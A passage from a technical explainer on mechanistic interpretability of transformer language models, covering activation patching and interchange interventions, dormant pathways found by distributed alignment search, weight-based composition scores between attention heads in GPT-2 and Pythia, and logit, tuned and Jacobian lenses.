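| Inverted name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position alone makes the model prefer "John", while inverting the name alone only halves its preference for "Mary". The position seems to be relative (how far back the first "John" was), because the result hardly changed when the replacements came from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The name movers therefore rely mostly on something like a pointer to a place in the text, and less on the identity of the name. A probe that decoded both the position and the name from the S-inhibition heads' output would not have shown which one the name movers rely on more.

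The pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

The circuit also shows how much total and direct effects can differ. The name movers have large direct effects, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which had contributed little before, took over. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so removing a component usually still has a visible effect, but that effect understates the component's importance.

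If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

Their circuit contains 26 heads and reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference. But it is incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart.

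### Interchange interventions

One vector can carry several pieces of information in different directions, and patching the whole vector replaces them all. An interchange intervention can replace just one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\hat{h} = \mathcal{A}^{-1}\bigl((I - D)\,\mathcal{A}(h) + D\,\mathcal{A}(h')\bigr).$$

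Here $h$ is the activation to change, $h'$ is its value on the other input, $\mathcal{A}$ is an invertible map into new coordinates, and $D$ selects which of those coordinates to copy. If $D$ selects all of them, this is ordinary activation patching. If $\mathcal{A}$ is a rotation and $D$ selects one coordinate, the intervention changes the activation along a single direction $v$ of length one:

$$\hat{h} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

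That direction could be one that the output layer associates with a word, and the network could be one that controls a robot.

These interventions can test a claim about a whole algorithm. For the sentences about Mary and John, a researcher might propose that the network determines whether the repeated name came first and then chooses the name in the other position. For any pair of inputs, the researcher can work out what this algorithm would answer on one input if the value of "the repeated name came first" were taken from the other. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network gives that answer after the swap.

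The researcher still needs to know which direction carries the variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a map that makes the swaps produce the predicted answers.

### Dormant pathways

DAS accepts any direction that produces the predicted answers, even one that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a tiny network. The network turns a number $x$ into three activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output always equals $x$, and only the third activation passes $x$ on. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

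Suppose a researcher runs this network on $x = 1$, which gives $(1, 0, 1)$, and patches in the run on $x = 5$, which gives $(5, 0, 5)$, along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third activation. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and produces $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had copied $x$. The difference between the runs came from the disconnected activation and changed the output through the dormant one. Patching either of them alone would not have changed the output.

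Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but it contributes little to the circuit. They used DAS to find a direction for the repeated name's position in that MLP's activations, and another in the residual stream just after the layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100%, the two logits are equal on average, and above that the wrong name's logit is higher.

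| What the patch replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without the part that the receiver ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Replacing the MLP's activation only along the learned direction lowers the logit difference by almost half, but replacing the whole activation raises it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero eliminates most of the direction's effect. In the residual stream, where the S-inhibition heads write the position, all three interventions have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues still found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

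Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because the direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Their own studies often reach much higher accuracy, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues argue that a 46.7% shift from one component is still substantial, because networks often combine several contributions and three shifts of that size would change the answer.

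Wu and colleagues also object that removing the ignored part can make a sound direction fail. In the tiny network, the sound direction is (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives 1.8 instead of 5, but this result depends on leaving that vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one before patching along it, and the output is then 5. The misleading direction also passes this version of the test. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so removing the ignored part from either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test separates sound directions from misleading ones.

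Whatever one calls the MLP direction, the −8% result is strong evidence that the name movers don't get the position from this MLP in ordinary runs. The MLP could contain two position signals that cancel each other, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because they expect to find a similar direction in almost every MLP between two components that communicate.

### Harmless and pernicious off-distribution patches

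The patched activation (3, 2, 1) doesn't have the form $(x, 0, x)$, so no input would make the tiny network produce it. Grant and colleagues show that patches often take activations off-distribution like this. For example, if the ordinary activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ centered at the origin, then combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in language models for three common methods, including a version of DAS.

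An off-distribution patch is harmless if the receiver doesn't respond to the unusual part. This happens when that part lies in directions that the receiver's matrix maps to zero, or when the receiver uses only the sign of a number and the patch changes only its size.

The patch is pernicious if it activates a pathway that stays silent on ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, a network assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is above zero. Ordinary class A inputs activate either the first or the second unit, and class B inputs activate none of the three. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation produces the expected answer, A. But for one of the two class B inputs, the patch activates only the third unit, which no ordinary input activates.

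The same patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a context signal to the network, which normally makes it give a third answer, C, when the signal exceeds 1. After the patch, the network answers C when the signal exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only with weaker signals would miss this change.

A hidden pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control the answer, but it is a serious problem if the claim is that the network passes information along that direction in ordinary runs.

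### Tests with a known answer

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which patches succeed for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made this testable by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't change the models' answers, but a patch could activate them. Switching the pathways off showed whether a successful patch had depended on them.

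A misleading patch can produce an activation close to ordinary ones. Liu and Chen studied a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". By two standard distance measures, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. They suggest that such a pathway lets a small, typical-looking adjustment change the model's choice.

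Examining what happened after the patch worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later MLP neuron to the range of values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, this score ranked misleading successes above genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time on average (chance is 50%). When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models. More elaborate versions did better in some of these cases, but none was reliable.

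DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual downstream activity reduced this share from nearly 100% to under 5%. Grant and colleagues had instead proposed keeping the patched activation itself close to ordinary ones. The results on distance suggest that this would not be enough by itself, and Grant and colleagues also warn that it doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

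In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches of the standard kinds depended on neurons outside their usual range. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on such neurons. The low figure for standard patches is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out hidden pathways that keep every neuron in range. When such pathways were planted, the same check detected at most 2.6% of misleading successes.

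### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses a linear map $\mathcal{A}$. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed, according to Liu and Chen, that sufficiently expressive maps can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues add that this result rests on several assumptions.

If the map has no limits, passing the test is not evidence that the network computes the algorithm's variables. Suppose every input gives a different activation. The map can then use a lookup table to identify the input from the activation, run the proposed algorithm on it, and store the algorithm's variables in separate coordinates. After a swap changes one of these variables, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Every swap could then succeed even if only the map computes those variables.

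High interchange accuracy is therefore evidence about the network only if the map is too simple to do this. Restricting the map to linear functions helps, but it requires assuming that the network stores the variables linearly. Linear maps can also fit too well. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a remark by Sutter and colleagues that a linear map sometimes reaches a higher accuracy than the network itself.

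### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated why patching a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole activation moves the logit difference by 2 and patching a learned direction moves it by 6, patching the rest must move it by about −4. In an ordinary run the receiver gets both parts together, so the 6 overstates the effect of the sender's message.

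If this approximation holds for the MLP that Makelov and colleagues patched, the rest of its activation has an effect of about −55%, since patching the learned direction has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole activation has an effect of −8%. Even in the residual stream, where the learned direction is sound, patching it has a larger effect (140.7%) than patching the whole activation (123.6%).

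The excess arises largely because DAS commonly uses an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction it learned at the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training it to match the effect of replacing the entire input removed most of the excess at that state. Ranking methods by effect size can therefore favour those that inflate the effect most.

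### Does an effect persist when another component changes?

A circuit description often combines measurements from patches made at one site at a time. This relies on a component's effect staying the same when another component changes. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that such patches can't always test whether it does.

Suppose component A produces a number $a$, and component B normally passes on the same number, so $b = a$. In the clean run both are 0. Two hypotheses about the output are

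$$y = a + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = a + b + 10a(b - a).$$

If a researcher patches A to 1, B recomputes to 1, and both hypotheses predict 2. If the researcher patches B to 3, A stays at 0, and both predict 3. Patching only A or only B cannot distinguish the hypotheses, whatever the value, because the extra term is zero when $a = 0$ or $b = a$. Patching A to 1 and B to 3 together does distinguish them, since the first hypothesis predicts 4 and the second predicts 24.

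Kadu and colleagues proved how this limitation grows with the number of sites when the connections between sites are linear and the hypotheses are cubic polynomials. Patching one site at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of this set of hypotheses when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. In GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-site patches always gave some evidence of these interactions, but it was often weak. In 171 of 185 runs, patching both sites made the interaction predicted from the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square.

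They also propose a direct test. The researcher measures the effect of replacing B's output twice, once with A clean and once with A changed, and compares the two:

$$\bigl[y(A', B') - y(A', B)\bigr] - \bigl[y(A, B') - y(A, B)\bigr],$$

where a prime marks a changed output. The result is zero if B's effect doesn't depend on A. It is 0 for the first hypothesis above and 30 for the second.

For the connection from an S-inhibition head to a name mover in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. When Kadu and colleagues repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the results met the size criteria they had set in advance. These findings support combining single-head measurements at that connection. Kadu and colleagues still call the finding exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

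### Precautions

Anyone who claims that a receiver takes a particular message from a sender can guard against these problems in several ways:

- **Patch at a bottleneck where possible.** Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through the residual stream there, so no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position. An MLP's activations don't have this property, which is why Makelov and colleagues consider the stream safer.
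- **Compare with the whole activation.** If a learned direction has a large effect and the whole activation has little or none, backups or cancelling signals are possible explanations, but the researcher should first suspect a dormant pathway or an exaggerated effect.
- **Use new inputs.** Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment that learned a direction from one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction may do nothing more than produce that particular answer. Makelov and colleagues' test for the position of a name used different names, objects and sentence templates.
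- **Limit and vary the map.** A linear map that works on new inputs is better evidence than a flexible one that doesn't. Training the same map on a randomly initialised network gives a baseline for how much of its success comes from the map.
- **Look downstream and change the context.** Later neurons should stay within their usual ranges, and the patch should have the expected effect in contexts that the researcher didn't use to find it.
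- **Patch in both directions, and patch pairs of components.** Noising and denoising together can reveal backups and joint requirements. If an explanation depends on two components acting together, the researcher should also change both in the same run.

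## Can a network's weights show which components can pass messages to each other?

Patching shows what a receiver gets from a sender on the inputs a researcher chooses. The weights are the same on every input, and they fix the directions in which each component writes and reads. If a sender writes with matrix $W$ and a receiver reads with matrix $R$, the receiver gets $RWu$, where $u$ is the sender's own input. Elhage and colleagues call the product $RW$ "virtual weights" because it acts like a direct connection between components, even if they are many layers apart. If $RW$ is zero, the receiver never reads what the sender writes. If it is large, the sender can affect the receiver, but whether it does depends on the input.

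### Three routes between attention heads

An attention head reads the stream through its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head can reach it by three routes. Let $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ be the matrix that turns what a head attends to into what it writes. Let $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ be the matrix that scores pairs of positions, so that the dot product of a query and a key is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. Now split the stream at each position into the earlier head's write, $W_{OV}u$, and everything else, $r$. The later head's score becomes

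$$r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK} (W_{OV} u_j) + (W_{OV} u_i)^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + (W_{OV} u_i)^\top W_{QK} (W_{OV} u_j).$$

The first term doesn't involve the earlier head. In the second, the earlier head changes the key at position $j$, and in the third it changes the query at position $i$. The fourth depends on both routes, and Wang proves that its normalised strength can't exceed that of either route alone. The earlier head can also change the values, which affects what the later head copies but not where it attends. In the table, the left matrix of each product belongs to the later head. The examples come from the Dursley sentence and the indirect-object circuit.

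| Route | Product | What the earlier head can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key composition | $W_{QK}\,W_{OV}$ | Which positions match the later head's query | Previous-token head to induction head |
| Query composition | $W_{QK}^\top\,W_{OV}$ | What the later head looks for | S-inhibition head to name mover |
| Value composition | $W_{OV}\,W_{OV}$ | What the later head copies | Duplicate-token head to S-inhibition head |

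Two heads linked by value composition act like a single new head that moves information in two steps. If one head finds the subject of a clause and the other attends to the previous clause, together they can fetch the subject of the previous clause. Elhage and colleagues found that such combinations mattered little in their two-layer model but thought they might matter more in larger ones.

### The composition score

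Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of a route with the composition score

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score can't exceed 1 because, as *formalizing composition* notes, the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms.

The singular value decomposition shows what the score measures. It writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which takes in one direction, multiplies by a gain, and puts out another direction. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. Suppose piece $k$ of the reader has gain $\sigma_k$, piece $\ell$ of the writer has gain $s_\ell$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the direction that the reader's piece takes in and the one that the writer's piece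 puts out. In the product $RW$, the two pieces connect with strength $\sigma_k s_\ell \cos\theta_{k\ell}$. The squares of these strengths add up to $\lVert RW \rVert^2$, while $\lVert R \rVert^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ and $\lVert W \rVert^2 = \sum_\ell s_\ell^2$. Dividing gives

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k'} \sigma_{k'}^2}, \quad q_\ell = \frac{s_\ell^2}{\sum_{\ell'} s_{\ell'}^2}.$$

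The weights $p_k q_\ell$ sum to one, so $C^2$ is an average of squared cosines in which directions with larger gains count for more.

For a pair of neurons, the sum has a single term. If the first neuron writes along (1, 0) and the second reads along (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and so is $C$. When the first writes a vector of length 10, the second receives 6 from it.

The score expected by chance depends on the dimension $d$. The squared cosines between a fixed direction and any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a randomly oriented direction has an expected squared cosine of $1/d$ with the fixed one. $C^2$ is a weighted average of such terms, so $E[C^2] = 1/d$ exactly, whatever the weights. In GPT-2 small, with $d = 768$, this corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036. A score of 0.6 would be far above chance there, but in the two-dimensional example it is below the chance level of $\sqrt{1/2}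 \approx 0.71$.

The highest possible score also depends on the pair of heads. Suppose one head writes with equal gain along 64 directions and another reads with equal gain along the same 64. The match is perfect, but only 64 of the 64 × 64 pairs of directions have a squared cosine of 1, and every pair has weight $1/64^2$. So $C^2 = 1/64$ and $C$ is only 0.125.

The composition score can depend as much on a reader's gains as on the directions it reads. If a reader has 90% of its squared gain in one direction and 10% in another, a neuron that writes along the first scores 0.95 and a neuron that writes along the second scores 0.32. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the score can reflect a few dominant directions instead of the overall overlap. Their projection kernel ignores gains and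 measures roughly how many dimensions two heads share, from 0 to 64 in GPT-2 small. Across all pairs of heads, the two measures give similar rankings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19, so a list of the strongest links depends heavily on which measure is used.

On average, the projection kernel gave higher ranks to heads from the indirect-object circuit in all three small models that Yamagiwa and colleagues tested. But the test covered only one circuit, and other circuits might favour other measures. Even the kernel's top 30 for each route omitted some of the circuit's known links. One reason to keep the gains is that a head that multiplies a direction by nearly zero can hardly use what arrives there.

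### Narrow channels in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, computed the composition score for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues then split each head into its 64 singular pieces and scored each piece separately, which revealed strong channels that had been hard to see among dozens of weak ones. One piece of the S-inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) had a score with the name mover head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. The other S-inhibition heads also had a dominant piece, and the duplicate-token head 3.0 had two that fed the S-inhibition heads.

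To test these channels, they measured how much more the name mover attended to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Deleting one dominant piece generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the best-matched piece of each S-inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. When they instead kept only the piece with the largest gain, it fell to 0.04, so the name mover does not use what these heads write most strongly.

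Each piece writes along a single line, so Merullo and colleagues could replace the output of head 8.10 with any point on its line. The name mover avoided the first name when they moved the point one way and the second name when they moved it the other way, whatever the names were. Since nothing in the replacement came from the sentence, this supports the earlier finding that the message is mostly a pointer to a position.

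They also used a laundry-list task, in which a prompt lists objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. Changing one piece could direct the name mover only to the first or last object in the original list. Changing the dominant pieces of three S-inhibition heads together gave a three-dimensional space in which each place in the list had its own region. With around nine or ten objects, these regions became small and broke up, which may help explain why the model does badly on long lists.

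Setting the three pieces to a point in the region for the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, the edit brought accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. The researchers had to supply the position of the right answer, so the edit shows only that the later components can act on a better message, not that the model can produce one.

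The method failed for key composition, as no piece of the previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its link to the induction head 5.5. This may be because the message has to identify one of about 50,000 tokens, which probably takes many directions, while "first name or second name" takes only one. Comparing whole heads does show the link. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a high overlap between what 4.11 writes and what induction heads read through their keys.

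### What the weights show about induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers usually identify them by their behaviour. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives a model 50 random tokens twice and adds up a head's attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its match in the first copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that in models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads form in the first half of the layers, so many later components could read from them.

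In the mechanism from the Dursley example, the later head has to read from the right parts of the stream and match the query to the key. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) treats these as separate steps. A high key-composition score is evidence about the reading step, but it doesn't show that the later head matches each token with itself.

Elhage and colleagues tested the matching step by multiplying the weight matrices along the whole path from the token embeddings, through the previous-token head, to the later head's attention score. The resulting matrix had mostly positive eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens increases the match with that same combination, as expected if the head looks for repeats. A high composition score doesn't make the eigenvalues positive, so their sign was separate evidence. Elhage and colleagues caution that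 positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of matching or copying but not proof.

### A map of seven models

Wang's communication map, from August 2026, extends the composition score to every sender-receiver pair, including pairs that involve individual neurons, the embeddings or the unembedding. It covers GPT-Neo-125M, three sizes of GPT-2 and three Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 633 million pairs and the largest Pythia model has 134 billion. The method computes the scores exactly without multiplying the full matrices, so even the largest map takes 11 minutes on one graphics card.

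For each pair of heads, Wang compares $C^2$ with the values it would take if one head's directions were rotated at random. Averaged over the three routes, 70% to 89% of the pairs in each model are more than two standard deviations from chance. In models with random weights, 2% to 3% of pairs are that far above chance, and about as many are that far below.

Distance from chance can't identify the important links when most pairs are far from it, so Wang selects pairs that stand out from other trained pairs of the same kind and separated by the same number of layers. In GPT-2 small, this leaves 1,051 of 28,512 head-to-head routes. A standard algorithm for finding densely linked groups divides most heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their behaviour, and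 two of the three name movers. Head 4.11 is the strongest sender to every induction head by key composition, so the map recovers this link without running the model.

Wang then ablated the community by fixing each head's output at its average. The test text was 128 random tokens followed by the same 128, and Wang measured how much better the model predicted the second copy than the first. The table shows how much of this advantage each ablation removed in GPT-2 small.

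| Heads ablated | Copying advantage removed |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Head 4.11 alone | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads in the community | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and those 24 together | 72.9% |
| The whole community | 94.7% |
| Random sets matched to the whole community (median) | 1.9% |

Disrupting head 4.11 and the other 24 heads together does far more damage than the sum of disrupting each one alone, which suggests that they compensate for each other. Testing one head at a time would miss most of their contribution.

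The result is good evidence that the community contains what copying needs, but weaker evidence for the links between its heads, because fixing a head's output affects everything that receives it, including the output layer. Wang ablated only this community, whose function was already known, so nobody has shown what the other four do. The controls were also less clear in some models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and ablating it removed 97.1% of the advantage. Random sets with the same number of heads per layer, which had to include 222 of the community's own heads, removed 90.5%. Sets of the same size from outside the community removed 2.9%. In GPT-Neo, sets from outside the community removed 63.5%.

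Wang also looked for directions in the stream that many components share. The method adds up each direction's scores across all the heads' matrices, the embeddings and the unembedding, and keeps the ten best directions. It then picks the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about particular tokens. For the Pythia models, which have no position embeddings, this choice also uses activations. Deleting the two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding removed 82% to 96% of the copying advantage in six models, while deleting two random directions removed 3% or less. Wang left out GPT-Neo because random deletions removed most of its advantage.

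This deletion also raised loss on natural text, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. A rise of 8 nats means that the probability the model gives to the right next token typically falls by a factor of about 3,000, so the two deleted directions are necessary for much more than induction in the Pythia models. Deleting the two directions along which activations vary most damaged copying by a comparable amount in five of the six models, but in the GPT-2 models it raised loss on natural text much more than the first deletion did.

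### Pairs that avoid each other

In GPT-2 small, 34% of pairs of heads score below chance for key composition and 65% for value composition. A score below chance means that the directions the receiver reads from are closer to perpendicular to the directions the sender writes in than random ones would be. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that most heads in their small models compose much less than random matrices do.

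Training produces this avoidance. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of Pythia-160m's key-composition pairs were above chance and almost none were below. Avoidance appeared over the next 3,000 steps, and by the end 27% of these pairs were below chance. Avoidance might protect a receiver from irrelevant writes in a crowded stream, but Wang does not explain why it is so common for values.

### From permitted channels to traffic

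A high score shows that the weights permit a message, but not that the sender ever sends it, because the score treats all of the sender's possible inputs as equally common. Suppose a sender takes the input $(u_1, u_2)$ and writes $(10u_1, u_2)$, and on ordinary text $u_1$ is always 0 while $u_2$ varies. A receiver that reads only the first coordinate has a $C$ of 0.995 but always receives 0, while a receiver that reads only the second has a $C$ of 0.1 and receives everything the sender writes. The pathway to the first receiver is dormant, like the one in the tiny network of Makelov and colleagues.

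Attention adds further conditions. In value composition, the later head passes on a message only if it attends to the position that holds the message. In key composition, the earlier head affects the later head's attention only if it writes different things at different positions, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

Normalisation is a smaller problem for the map than for some other weight analyses. Wang folds the fixed part of normalisation into the reading matrices. The remaining rescaling, which depends on the input, doesn't change the ranking of senders to one receiver, but it makes the strength of a chain of several links uncertain. A sender with a score of zero can also affect a receiver by changing this rescaling. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave normalisation out of their head-to-head scores, and report that this kind of folding can change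 composition scores substantially.

Many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The matrix used to compare a query with a key then varies with the distance between their positions, which Merullo and colleagues regard as a barrier to calculating query and key composition. Wang's formula omits the rotation, so for the Pythia models it is exact only when a token attends to itself. In the 2026 models that replace the plain sum with input-dependent mixing, the weights alone don't determine the strength of a route.

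Messages can also travel through intermediate components. A head may affect a later one through an MLP, but the MLP is nonlinear, so the path can't be reduced to a product of matrices. The map includes the links into and out of each neuron, but how much of a message gets through depends on whether the neuron is active. Another component can also cancel a write before it reaches the receiver. Head 4.7 in GPT-2 small may be a relay. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it reads directions in which many earlier heads write, writes in directions that many later heads read, and attends mostly to its own position. But the residual stream would carry the earlier writes forward even without this head, and Yamagiwa and colleagues have not isolated what the head adds.

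Some evidence connects the weights to the messages that components actually pass. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons with scores of at least 0.5, whereas chance predicts none. On natural text, the activations of these pairs have a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, although two neurons can also correlate because they respond to the same input. Wang also ran a causal test, in which ablating the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores into the induction heads removed 19.5% of the copying advantage, while ablating matched random sets removed about 0.1%.

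But a high rank doesn't guarantee a large effect. Merullo and colleagues searched the weights for unknown senders to the name mover 9.9, and head 8.3 had the highest-scoring piece of any earlier head. This head seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "I am eating", about 35% of its attention went to an earlier noun that suited the verb, such as "pork", and about 5% to one that didn't. Adding a large multiple of the piece's output direction to the stream raised the name mover's attention to the same word only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent across examples.

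## What does a message say when it is read through the model's own output layer?

Patching and weight analysis can show that a message matters to a receiver, but a researcher still has to work out what the message is about. A lens suggests an answer by using the output layer, the one receiver whose input we can already translate into words. The output layer's unembedding matrix turns the last vector in the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a researcher converts an earlier activation into the form this matrix expects, the matrix produces a ranked list of words for that activation too.

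### One formula with three maps

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, and norm the model's final normalisation. Three lenses all compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr),$$

but they use different matrices $M_\ell$ and constant vectors $b_\ell$:

| Lens | $M_\ell$ | $b_\ell$ | Receiver it assumes |
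|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | The identity, which changes nothing | 0 | The output layer, reading the activation immediately |
| Tuned lens (2023) | Fitted to predict the model's final output | Fitted in the same way | An observer who has learned which outputs usually follow such activations |
| Jacobian lens (2026) | An average of derivatives | 0 | All later layers, at this position and later ones, averaged over many texts |

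The Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, where Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. This one gives the effect of a small change in the activation at position $t$ on the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The lens uses the average

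$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t,$$

over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the derivatives stop one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.) Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ belongs to one token and is that token's lens vector. The larger an activation's dot product with a token's lens vector, the higher the token ranks.

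Averaging over texts separates a direction's general effect from its effect in one particular text. Suppose that adding a little "Mars" to the stream raises the score of "Mars" by 0.4 in each of three texts. It also raises the score of "red" by 0.9 in one text, which contains a question about the planet's colour, and by 0 in the other two. "Red" would rank first in that text alone, but "Mars" ranks first on average, with 0.4 against 0.3 for "red".

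### Why the logit lens fails early and the tuned lens skips ahead

The logit lens works only if a layer stores a concept along the direction that the output layer uses for the corresponding word. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to do this. Earlier layers can use whatever directions suit later layers, which may rotate, amplify and mix them before the output. Belrose and colleagues, who developed the tuned lens, found that the logit lens was unreliable in early layers and failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

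Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt that requires the model to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards.

The tuned lens goes straight to the answer because it is trained to predict the output as accurately as possible. If "red" can be predicted from an activation, ranking "Mars" first would make the prediction worse. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens only because of the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

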